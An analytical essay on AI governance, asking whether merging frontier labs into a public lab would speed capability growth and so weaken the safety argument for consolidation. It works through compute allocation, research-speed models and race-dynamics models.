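# Whether faster capability growth in a public AI lab undercuts the safety case for consolidation

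## The argument for consolidation, the speed objection and the reply

Consolidation means bringing the frontier AI work of several companies into a single *public lab* that the government owns or directly controls. Those who favor it on safety grounds argue that companies with rivals to beat and products to sell build powerful AI faster than they can make it safe, and that a public lab would have no such reason to hurry. Some critics raise the *speed objection*, that a public lab freed from product work would reach superhuman AI sooner and so leave less time for safety. The usual response, the *own-pace reply*, is that a lab without rivals need not go as fast as it can, so its extra speed does no harm.

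The *safety case for consolidation* is the argument that consolidation would lower the risk of catastrophe from AI. In engineering, a "safety case" is a document, like the one nuclear plant operators have to produce. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that AI developers might have to submit "a structured case that the training run is acceptably safe" before they train a very large model. A public lab might write such documents too, and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends them at formal checkpoints, but they have no bearing on whether the lab should exist.

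The question is timely in late 2026 because the heads of the leading companies are asking the government to restrain them. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios story, reports that on November 30 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested giving the government authority to block training or releases, while Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become. No new law had followed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first appeal, and some commentators had begun to call for outright public ownership, including Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*.

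### What frontier labs do

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. To train a model, a lab runs large amounts of text and other data through many thousands of specialized chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Both stages use computing power, or *compute*. Belfield estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took 10,000 times as much compute to train as GPT-2 (2019), and expects a single frontier training run to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars. Very few firms can afford that. Belfield counts five to ten companies worldwide that anyone governing the frontier would have to deal with, and a government that wanted to merge the labs in its own country would have fewer to deal with.

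*Product work* is building, selling and running AI services for customers. It includes the compute used to serve them, such as the chip time ChatGPT needs to redraft a letter. *Research compute* is the computing power a lab uses to train new models and run experiments, such as a week-long trial of a new training method. Both draw on the same stock of chips, though *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, a 2026 Townhall opinion column, gives an unattributed estimate that frontier developers use less than 40 percent of their compute for inference.

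*Superhuman AI* is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. Forecasters use a nearly identical concept, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Many researchers expect labs to get there by *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. A model might devise a better training method, test it and use it to train the next model, which would then do the same job better. Because AI researchers run on chips, extra chips would give a lab more researchers as well as more experiments.

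The *threshold* is the capability level on this path at which a system first becomes dangerous enough that a careful developer would stop to do safety work. One candidate is the first model able to run an AI lab's research without human help. People place the threshold differently. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, places the "crucial time", when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is most valuable, between human-level and superintelligent AI. AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive slowing should begin at about the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI, but its members disagree about whether to start earlier.

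A project's *lead* is how much sooner it would reach the threshold than its nearest rival. If one lab would get there in January and the next in July, the first has a lead of six months. For scale, AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is about four to eight months ahead of China in raw capabilities. *Time at the threshold* is the number of months that a project spends on safety work after reaching the threshold and before going beyond it. A lab that stops in January and resumes in April has spent three months there. A lab determined to stay in front can't spend longer at the threshold than its lead, but it could be a year ahead and still not stop.

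### What form a public lab might take

The three main types of proposal for consolidation are a national project, a forced merger of companies, and an international lab. They differ in who would be in charge and in whether the public lab would actually give up product work.

Advocates of a national project can point to the oldest precedent, the atomic bomb. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas. The recommendation was a plan for speed, although some people present a national project as a way to slow down. Hastings-Woodhouse also describes how a government could build such a project without formally taking over any company.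 The Defense Production Act lets the president compel firms to accept contracts that national defense requires and control the distribution of essential supplies. A government that used those powers to corner the necessary chips would in effect ban frontier training anywhere else. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that lawyers dispute whether the president could use the Act this way without the approval of Congress or the courts.

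A national project could instead resemble the Apollo program, which Chessen and Martell (2025) compare with the Manhattan Project in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*. Each program cost about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product a year, or some $100 billion in today's terms. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single device, while Apollo was public and civilian and spread its technology widely. Chessen and Martell prefer an Apollo-style program that would put AI into schools, clinics and small businesses. Such a program would involve a great deal of product work and, as they describe it, would not require the companies to stop competing, so it may not amount to consolidation.

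A forced merger starts from the existing companies and is usually called nationalization, a word that covers a wide range of measures. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes them as stages, from compulsory reporting and tests, through government say over particular training runs and releases, then classified development inside the labs, to seizure. Most of these measures fall short of consolidation, because companies can report to a ministry or work under its supervision and still race each other. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that President Trump was open in June 2026 to partial government ownership of AI companies, but this would also fall short, because the government could hold stakes in several companies without merging them into one lab.

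Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, go further. They want the government to take over the two companies if investors lose faith in them, and to divide their work in two. The research side would operate like the national laboratories. The data centers would become something like a water or power utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated charges, and would keep serving the public. Schneier and Sanders also hope that cooperation would replace "perpetually dueling training runs". Companies could, in principle, merge their efforts without compulsion. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. This voluntary promise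 would not by itself put a government in charge.

An international lab would answer to several governments. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the companies. It would start with a pilot project, grow as the pilot proved itself, and only then absorb the remaining frontier projects. Access to advanced chips would give governments a reason to join. Belfield argues that the partnership would be safer and less adversarial than a purely national effort or one led by the big technology firms. But it would be one more competitor until it absorbed the other projects.

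Forethought sketches one hybrid, in which a central project would do only the initial, most expensive part of training, along with safety testing. The project would then share models close to the best available with private companies, which would adapt them, sell access and serve the customers.

### The three arguments in premises

The safety case for consolidation runs as follows.

- **C1.** Rivalry between labs, and the need to sell products, push each lab to build more capable AI faster than is safe.
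- **C2.** Consolidation would remove both pressures.
- **C3.** A lab under neither pressure could take the care that safety requires.
- **Conclusion.** Consolidation makes care possible, and so lowers the risk of catastrophe.

The reasoning behind C1 is that labs are in a race. A lab that spends three months testing a model loses customers and standing to a lab that does not, so each may hurry even if all would prefer to go slower. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* contains the standard worry that companies will sacrifice safety "in favour of the next best product or service". C2 is true almost by definition for the companies that the government merges, but more doubtful for anyone outside the merger. C3 is only the claim that the lab *could* take care. The conclusion also requires that it would, because a lab that could go slowly but does not is no safer than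 a company.

*Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post, includes an argument for consolidation that has little to do with pace: with fewer independent actors pushing toward AGI, there are fewer chances for one of them to build a system with the wrong goals. The speed objection does not answer that argument or settle other large questions about consolidation, such as whether one lab would be easier to protect from theft and whether it would put too much power in too few hands. Forethought discusses both questions at length.

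The speed objection grants that companies hurry and asks what they spend their resources on.

- **O1.** Product work absorbs a large share of a frontier lab's compute and staff.
- **O2.** A public lab would shed product work and move the compute and staff into research.
- **O3.** With more compute and staff on research, the public lab would reach superhuman AI sooner than the companies would have.
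- **O4.** The sooner superhuman AI arrives, the less time there is for safety work, and the greater the danger.
- **Conclusion.** Consolidation would make AI more dangerous in the very respect in which its advocates expect it to help.

On this view, the commercial pressure in C1 both speeds up and slows down AI development. The need to sell makes a company rush out its next model, but serving customers uses chips that would otherwise go into building the model after that. AI Futures Project relies on the second effect in its proposal to slow AI down by law, which would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 70 percent, on serving outside customers. The group observes that a 100 percent minimum would amount to a pause. By the same reasoning, a government that took the customers away would free up compute for building new models and speed AI up.

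O2 depends on the form that consolidation takes. It fits a secret project on the Manhattan model well but fits the Schneier and Sanders plan badly, since their utilities would keep the data centers busy with the public's requests. It also assumes that the government would replace the revenue that now comes from customers. O3 is open to doubt because a large state project might waste what it gained. Forethought expects that pooling the companies' compute would by itself speed up development, which gives the objector a second reason to expect faster progress, besides the end of product work. But it also expects that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might innovate less.

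A defender of consolidation can leave all these doubts aside and answer with the own-pace reply.

- **R1.** After consolidation, the public lab has no rivals.
- **R2.** So it can choose its own pace.
- **R3.** It would choose a safer pace than the companies do.
- **Conclusion.** The public lab's extra speed does no harm.

A defender of this argument can accept that product work absorbs compute and staff (O1), that a public lab would drop that work (O2), and even that superhuman AI would come sooner as a result (O3). The defender rejects O4, the step from "sooner" to "less safe", arguing that safety depends much more on how long the lab can work on a dangerous system before going further than on when that work begins.

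Suppose, using invented figures, that without consolidation the leading company would reach the threshold in month 36, a second company in month 38 and a foreign lab in month 42. The leader could pause for two months before a rival caught up. Now suppose the government merges the two companies, and the public lab, with no customers to serve, reaches the threshold in month 24. It can pause for up to eighteen months before the foreign lab catches up. Even if it spends only twelve months on safety work there, it moves on in month 36, when the leading company would have arrived without having done that work. Forethought similarly observes that the United States could speed up early to gain a bigger lead over China and so be able to go more slowly later, which it calls "somewhat paradoxical".

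The example also shows the two premises that the defender has added. The first is R1, that no rivals remain. Taken literally, it is stronger than the argument needs, since a foreign lab eighteen months behind does little harm, but any rival must stay well behind. If the foreign lab reacts to the merger by speeding up and arrives in month 30, the public lab's lead shrinks from eighteen months to six. The second is R3, that the lab would choose the safer pace. If the public lab reaches the threshold in month 24 and continues without pausing, the objector's forecast is entirely correct, because the dangerous system arrives a year earlier and gets no safety work. R2 adds little to R1 if we treat the lab and the government that owns it as a single chooser, because a presidential order to hurry then counts as a choice of the fast pace, and so as evidence against R3.

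Some defenders may prefer a milder version in which the public lab goes slowly from the start, without racing to the threshold or fully using the freed compute. They would then reject O3 as a forecast but accept that the lab *could* reach the threshold sooner. This version also needs both premises, and the first is harder to defend here because a lab that goes slowly early on builds no extra lead over a foreign rival.

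Advocates of consolidation already rely on R1 and R3. Their claim in C2 that consolidation would remove the pressure of rivalry assumes something like R1, and they need R3 to get from a lab that could be careful to a safer world. If either premise fails, the safety case is seriously weakened, whether or not anyone mentions speed. The speed objection gives a further reason to worry about such a failure, because a public lab that turned out to be no more patient than the companies would have all their chips and no customers to serve, and would reach superhuman AI sooner.

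## Product work, pooled computing power and the speed of a public lab

The objection that a public lab would advance capabilities faster focuses mostly on its not having to serve customers, but pooling the companies' chips would probably speed the lab up more than dropping product work would. Neither advantage would last long unless the government kept adding chips about as quickly as the companies do now.

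### How labs divide their compute

Frontier labs do not publish how they split computing power between customers and research, so outsiders estimate it from reported accounts. The best recent figure for a leading American lab covers Anthropic in 2025. It comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the chips and money behind AI, and is based on reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch takes to be its whole bill for research compute. It also expected revenue of $4.5 billion and had a gross margin of 40 percent, so the direct cost of serving customers was the other 60 percent of revenue, or $2.7 billion. Epoch treats all of that cost as compute. Customers thus accounted for $2.7 billion of a $6.8 billion total, or 39.7 percent.

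This is probably the source of the unattributed "less than 40 percent" in Joel Thayer's Townhall column. If so, he applied a figure from one company's near-final accounts for one year to the whole industry.

A public lab might not gain the full 40 percent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this business used roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's total compute in 2025. A lab may not have the operational control it would need to move those chips to research. Dropping customers would then free 30 chips in every 100 rather than 40, unless the government also compelled the cloud companies to free the other 10.

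Inference also includes more than product work, because a lab runs models for its own staff as well as for customers. This internal use is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software) has recently doubled about every month. A public lab would do more of this, so total inference overstates the computing power that ending product work could free.

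The split may also have changed since 2025, because sales have grown so quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in 2026. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter. At gross margins of 40 to 80 percent, the range Epoch uses for Anthropic, serving customers would cost the two companies $21 billion to $63 billion a year, or 23 to 70 percent of their combined compute spending of roughly $90 billion. The calculation is crude, and its figures cover different months. It leaves 40 percent as a reasonable middle value, but nobody outside the labs knows the share today.

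Some forecasters expect product work to take up less of a lab's compute as the lab approaches the threshold. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projects that once AI systems do much of a leading company's research, the company will use only about 20 percent of its compute to serve outside customers, with 35 percent going to experiments and another 20 percent to generating training data. If that is right, dropping product work at that point would free little compute.

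### What extra chips do for research

Suppose a lab uses 60 of every 100 chips for research and 40 to serve customers. If it dropped its customers, it could put all 100 into research, which is 1.67 times as many. Most of the extra chips would probably go to experiments, since Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a minority of research compute at OpenAI in 2024 and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. But research would not go 1.67 times faster, because people would still have to devise the experiments, find the bugs and interpret the results.

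Economists often describe a mix of inputs like this with a Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. For AI research, a simple version is:

research speed = (researchers' labor)^0.5 × (research compute)^0.5

With a power of 0.5, a lab needs four times the compute to double its speed. The 0.5 is an assumption that gives labor and compute equal weight. Survey answers that AI forecasters have relied on imply a slightly lower power for compute, about 0.43. Raising 1.67 to the power 0.43 gives 1.25, and to the power 0.5 gives 1.29. On these assumptions, ending product work would make research 25 to 29 percent faster.

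Both powers come from surveys of what people think would happen if a lab had more or less compute, not from measurements. A clean test would require changing one lab's compute while holding everything else fixed. The estimates are also meant for changes near the present level, and they become less reliable for a lab with several times the compute of any existing one.

The exponent on compute should rise as AI takes over the research, because chips would then supply researchers as well as experiments. Adding AI researchers brings diminishing gains, since ten working side by side achieve less than one working ten times as fast. If the number of parallel researchers has an exponent of 0.5 within the labor term, it adds 0.25 to the exponent on compute, bringing it to about 0.75. Ending product work would then make research about 1.47 times as fast.

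The same calculation applies to a merger. Three equal labs would have three times the compute of one, making research 1.6 to 1.73 times as fast. If the merged lab also stopped serving customers, it would have 300 chips on research for every 60 that one lab had before. That is five times the compute, which would make research 2 to 2.2 times as fast.

These numbers apply to the moment after the change. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a reason to think the extra speed would fade. It models the length of software task that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, which depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve faster when a lab has more compute for experiments, but they may also get harder to improve as the easy ideas are used up. In the model, these two effects balance when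 compute grows at a steady rate. Task length then grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one rate halves the other.

Their equations imply that a single jump in compute speeds up a lab's research only temporarily. The lab uses up its easier ideas sooner, and the pace drifts back to what it was, with half of the adjustment over in a matter of months. The lab keeps a lead equal to the time that ordinary growth would have needed to supply the same increase in compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. At that rate, a 1.67-fold increase takes a little over four months, so a lab that dropped its customers would end up that far ahead of where it would have been.

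Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on two families of published AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, task length rose with training compute along nearly the same straight line in both families, though the trend flattened somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues call this evidence limited. Their model also rules out a *software-only singularity*, a runaway in which AI researchers keep improving AI software without needing more chips. It therefore fits the years before automated research better than the years after.

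The table compares the illustrative results. The months in the last column are calculated on the assumption that compute would have grown fourfold a year with or without the change.

| Change | Research compute | Speed at first, people doing the research | Speed at first, AI doing the research | Time eventually saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End product work (40% of compute) | 1.67 times | 1.25–1.29 times | 1.5 times | 4 months |
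| Merge three equal labs | 3 times | 1.6–1.7 times | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Both | 5 times | 2.0–2.2 times | 3.3 times | 14 months |

Ending product work would triple a lab's research compute, as a three-way merger would, only if customers were using two-thirds of the lab's compute. In the crude 2026 calculation above, customers' share is that high only at the lowest profit margins in the range.

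The merger figures are probably too high, because the labs differ in how much compute they have. Epoch AI measures compute in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million (with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million), Anthropic had somewhat over 1 million, and those two and xAI together had under 4 million. Merging the three would give OpenAI's researchers at most 2.3 times the compute they had and let them work 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Bringing in Google DeepMind and Meta would add more compute, as would requisitioning chips from outside the labs. The three companies used only about 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute, though much of the rest is already doing other work and some of it is in other countries.

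Labs also learn from each other already. Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that innovations in the industry "are quickly copied and absorbed within months". Researchers take ideas with them when they change employers, and rivals can see from a published model what is possible. So each lab gets part of the benefit of the others' experiments without a merger. Pooling would shorten the delay and end some duplicated work, but it would not triple the ideas available to a lab.

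The merger figures, however, leave out the researchers. Combining three staffs in one lab would add about 30 percent to its speed, if everyone stayed and speed scales with headcount to the same 0.25 power as before. The lab might also spend its extra chips on something other than capability. AI Futures Project notes that some AI safety research needs large amounts of compute for experiments and for monitoring AI systems as they run.

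### Meta's pledge

If dropping customers would speed up a lab, taking on more should slow it down. Zuckerberg made a similar argument in September 2026, after several rivals had backed a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported his reply on X that each lab could set its own pace. He added that "committing the significant majority of compute towards serving people" was among the best ways to develop the technology safely, and contrasted it with racing toward recursive self-improvement. He was not discussing a public lab, but if he is right, a public lab without customers would give up one of the best safety measures available, which is close to the speed objection.

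In a column, Thayer says that Meta has pledged to do this and urges the other developers to commit at least 75 percent of their compute to customers. The nearest thing to a written pledge is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay that Zuckerberg published a month earlier. He writes that Meta, other frontier labs and cloud companies must together build enough compute to "allocate enough to recursive self-improvement to remain competitive" while committing the significant majority to people's own goals. He gives no percentage or date and proposes no outside check. His wording would let Meta spend more on self-improvement if rivals did, provided it also bought more chips for its users.

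A lab's promise to give customers a certain share of its compute does not limit the amount it keeps. Suppose a lab gives customers 75 percent of its compute and its total compute quadruples in a year. The remaining 25 percent is then as large as all the compute the lab had the year before.

A fixed share would still make a lab slower than it could otherwise be. Raising the customers' share from 40 to 75 percent would cut research from 60 chips in every 100 to 25, and by the formula above, research would run at about two-thirds of its former speed. As Zuckerberg words it, Meta's pledge does not commit the company to such a change, and he does not disclose how Meta divides its compute now.

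The essay also contains an argument that weakens the case for relying on shares of compute. Zuckerberg suggests that a self-improving AI system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. Such a system could outweigh everything else while running on a small part of the world's chips, so a lab that gave most of its chips to customers could still produce it. He describes this outcome as the danger to avoid. His remedy is for many labs and users to have powerful AI at the same time, so that each keeps the others in check. He does not argue for going more slowly, and he warns that delaying American releases by even a month could hurt the country's leadership. His September remark supports the premise that customers divert compute from self-improvement, but it is weaker support for the idea that the diversion makes anyone safe.

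### What customers pay for

Product work uses chips, but it also brings in money to pay for them. In 2025 Anthropic took in $4.5 billion and spent $2.7 billion serving paying customers, which left $1.8 billion. That covered less than half of its $4.1 billion bill for research compute, before salaries and other costs. The company expected to lose $5.2 billion that year and relied on investors, who expected revenue from future customers, to cover the loss. A public lab that ended product work would immediately lose its revenue and the reason for anyone to invest in it.

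In a shortage, customers and researchers compete for the same chips. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, describes how a new image tool brought ChatGPT a million users in an hour in March 2025. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had borrowed compute from its research division to meet the demand. Over time, though, that demand helped OpenAI raise money for more chips. Its cloud compute bill rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to figures Epoch AI cites, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion in 2026.

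A government would have to find money on this scale every year to keep a public lab growing. In their peak years, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took a share of the US economy that would come to roughly $100 billion a year today. OpenAI and Anthropic together already spend about $90 billion a year on compute alone. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending has recently tripled each year and Anthropic's has quadrupled. If that continued, the two would spend about $310 billion in the following year, about three times what Apollo or the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Those growth rates may well not last for the companies either. But the companies can raise money as fast as investors and customers will supply it, while Congress normally appropriates funds year by year and has other programs to fund.

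Cloud companies own nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. If the government took over the labs, it would inherit their rental contracts and have to pay the bills, but it would not own the chips.

In the fading-speed model, how long the public lab keeps its advantage depends heavily on funding. Suppose the companies' compute would have quadrupled each year, while the public lab's only doubles because appropriations lag behind what investors would have paid. A lab that had only stopped serving customers would lose its advantage in about nine months, when the companies would have had as much research compute as it has. The advantage would last about 19 months for a merger of three equal labs, and about 28 for a merger that also ended product work. After that, the public lab would fall behind where the companies would have been. These times are illustrative, like the rest of the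 model's figures, but the speed objection would hold over several years only if the government matched or nearly matched the companies' growth.

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former technical employee of a frontier lab writing as jhallard, describes several loops that help the leading labs stay ahead. The best models attract users, whose requests, corrections and preferences become training data for the next model. Usage also brings in revenue, which supports the company's valuation and helps it raise money for chips and staff. Better coding models then help the lab's own engineers build the next model faster. A public lab could keep the coding loop, since its staff would use its own models. It would lose most of the training data from users unless it found a substitute, such as use by government employees, who are fewer and might ask for a narrower range of things.

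Competitive pressure is another source of speed, and a public lab would lose whatever part of it came from the companies it absorbed.

A public lab that kept its customers, as under the Schneier and Sanders plan, would keep the revenue and data they provide but gain no chips for research. A government might give up that revenue and replace it in full during a war or a crisis, but that seems much less likely in ordinary budget years.

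### What would slow a public lab down

A lab's progress depends on its staff as well as its compute, and a government takeover could slow them down or drive them away. jhallard tries to show this with a thought experiment in which the government forces Anthropic to remove some of the refusals it has trained into its model. Staff obey, but they stop working late, write paperwork to protect themselves and take twice as long as usual. Three or four people whom the lab can't easily replace leave within a month, starting with senior researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. Each departure forces the teams to reorganize. Investors become alarmed, so the government guarantees the company's debts and in return demands board seats, reports and classified projects. Security clearances then divide the staff into groups that cannot talk freely, and the government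 ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

The story is invented, and jhallard has no data on how large such effects would be, but it helps explain why a lab might be easier to damage than a steel mill. There is no written recipe for a frontier model. Experienced people decide which experiments to trust and when to risk a training run, and much of what they know exists only in their heads. Meta offered top researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but, as of early 2026, had still not caught up with the leading American labs. Many of the most important researchers are already so rich that money would not keep them there if they disliked working for the government.

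jhallard's story only partly applies to consolidation, because it puts just one company under pressure, and that company's customers and employees can move to its competitors. If the government merged every frontier lab in the country, an unhappy researcher would have no other domestic frontier lab to join. Fewer researchers might leave, but those who did would be more likely to retire, go abroad or do something else, taking their knowledge out of the national effort rather than to another lab within it.

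With equal powers on labor and compute in the formula, a lab that drops its customers and ends up with 1.67 times the research compute roughly breaks even if it loses 40 percent of its effective research labor. Losing a handful of people, rather than 40 percent of the staff, might be enough to cause that loss if jhallard is right that so few can decide whether a lab is at the frontier.

A single lab would also make fewer independent bets. OpenAI committed early to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and jhallard credits that decision for its continuing strength in mathematics and science. Other labs designed and trained their models differently. If three labs each pursue a different idea with a 20 percent chance of working in a given year, the chance that at least one works is 49 percent. A public lab that backed only one of the three would have a 20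 percent chance. It would have enough chips to pursue all three, but its managers would have to be willing to fund approaches they doubted. Competing companies can each pursue their own idea without persuading skeptical managers at their rivals.

Poor management could also slow a public lab. When several companies compete, the best-run one tends to get ahead, and the others can see what they are doing wrong. The government appoints a public lab's managers, and there is no comparable domestic lab to judge them against. Thousands of small, poor decisions about hiring, code, data and priorities could slow the lab more than the extra chips speed it up.

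None of this means a public lab must be slow. The Manhattan Project tested a bomb about three years after it began, despite strict secrecy and a large bureaucracy. But it had wartime funding, and its scientists believed they were in a race with Germany. A public lab created to take more care might not inspire the same effort.

### The net effect

No one has measured how much bureaucracy, departures and lost bets would slow a public lab, so estimating its overall speed requires a guess. Suppose they cut a public lab's research speed by 20 to 50 percent. The extra chips would multiply speed by about 1.6 if customers take 20 percent of compute and the merged labs are unequal, and by about 2.2 if customers take 40 percent and the labs are equal. Together, these figures put a public lab at 0.8 to 1.8 times the speed of the leading company for perhaps the first year or two. A modest gain is more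 likely than a loss, because most of that range is above 1. The range is wide mainly because the size of the slowdown is unknown, and better data on compute would not narrow it much.

Pooling computing power adds more speed than ending product work. On these assumptions, ending product work by itself gives a speedup of at most about 1.3 times, and a 20 percent loss from bureaucracy and departures would cancel nearly all of that. An objection that relies only on the end of product work is therefore weak. It is much stronger if it also counts the merger, which advocates of consolidation cannot give up because it is what they are proposing.

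Over a longer period, the lab's speed depends on funding. If the government let the lab's compute grow much more slowly than the companies' would have, the lab would lose its advantage within two or three years, and a slow enough program could delay superhuman AI. Once AI systems do most of the research, chips matter more and staff departures matter less, so a merger that makes research 1.6 to 1.7 times faster today could then make it 2.3 times faster. The speed objection is therefore strongest if the government merges the labs shortly before the threshold and spends whatever it takes, and weakest if it merges them early with an ordinary budget.

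## How rivals set a lab's pace, and which would remain

The own-pace reply assumes that a public lab would have no rivals. Merging the American companies would end today's closest rivalries, but Chinese developers would remain, a few months behind. How much that matters depends on why rivals make a developer hurry and how close they have to be to do so.

### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

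*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of the problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

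A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all *n* teams choose the same level of safety. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting someone else win, so the cut gains it ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

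*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If the right-hand side is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

In a second version, every team can see every team's capability. The strongest team always wins, and it only has to go fast enough to discourage the runner-up. Its safety equals its lead in capability divided by *e*, capped at 1. The table gives the risk in both versions for μ = *e* = 1.

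| Teams | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss a single team, and their formulas assume a rival to overtake. The top row follows from the set-up, because a lone team wins whatever it does. It gains nothing by cutting safety, so it chooses complete safety.

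Extra teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more for winning than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues still think encouraging groups to merge is the most useful way to reduce the number of teams.

The model supports the own-pace reply, because in it a lab is careful if it has no rivals or a large enough lead over them. But it also implies that a national merger may not reduce the risk. Suppose four companies race with an enmity of 0.5, and a merger leaves one American lab facing one Chinese lab with an enmity of 1. In the version where no team knows any team's capability, the risk depends on *e* × *n*, which is 2 both before and after, so the merger makes the race no safer. The numbers are invented, but rival governments may well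 mind losing to each other more than rival companies do.

### How fast three labs would go, and how fast one would

Teams in that model choose how careful to be, and their speed follows from that choice. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models pace directly. Each lab decides how much of its compute to devote to capability research during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that devotes less arrives later but has learned more about safety by the time it reaches each new level. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them. One lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

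Gan measures the pressure to hurry by how much a lab requires an extra month of delay to reduce the danger before it will accept the delay. A group of labs under a common rule accepts the month if it cuts cumulative hazard by 0.25 percent, which is just enough to make up for the later payoff. For small risks, cumulative hazard is nearly the same as probability. Each of three racing labs requires a cut of 8.3 percent. Half a point of the difference arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates. The other 7.5 points arise because a lab that arrives a month earlier takes some of its rivals' chances of winning. With only one lab, neither addition applies, and the figure is 0.25 percent again.

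In Gan's main scenario, three labs spend half their compute on research and finish the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance. Two racing labs take about 28 months, with a 53 percent chance. Four or five labs race as hard as the model allows and finish in under 15 months.

These figures cannot prove that rivalry drives the companies' speed, because Gan assumes it does. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose to spend half their compute on research. The calculation shows how much the prize would have to attract labs for them to make that choice. The added risk from racing also depends on the level of danger. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, racing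 adds 21 percentage points of risk compared with a common rule, against 69 points in the main scenario.

Gan leaves out foreign rivals, but his two-lab case roughly represents a world with one American public lab and one equally strong foreign lab. The race in that case is slower than today's but still far faster than a lone lab would choose. By Gan's formulas, a lab one year ahead of its only rival still faces about two-thirds of the pressure to speed up that it would face if they were level. Armstrong and colleagues are more hopeful about the effect of a lead because in their model a large enough lead settles the race, while in Gan's a latecomer can still win the customers.

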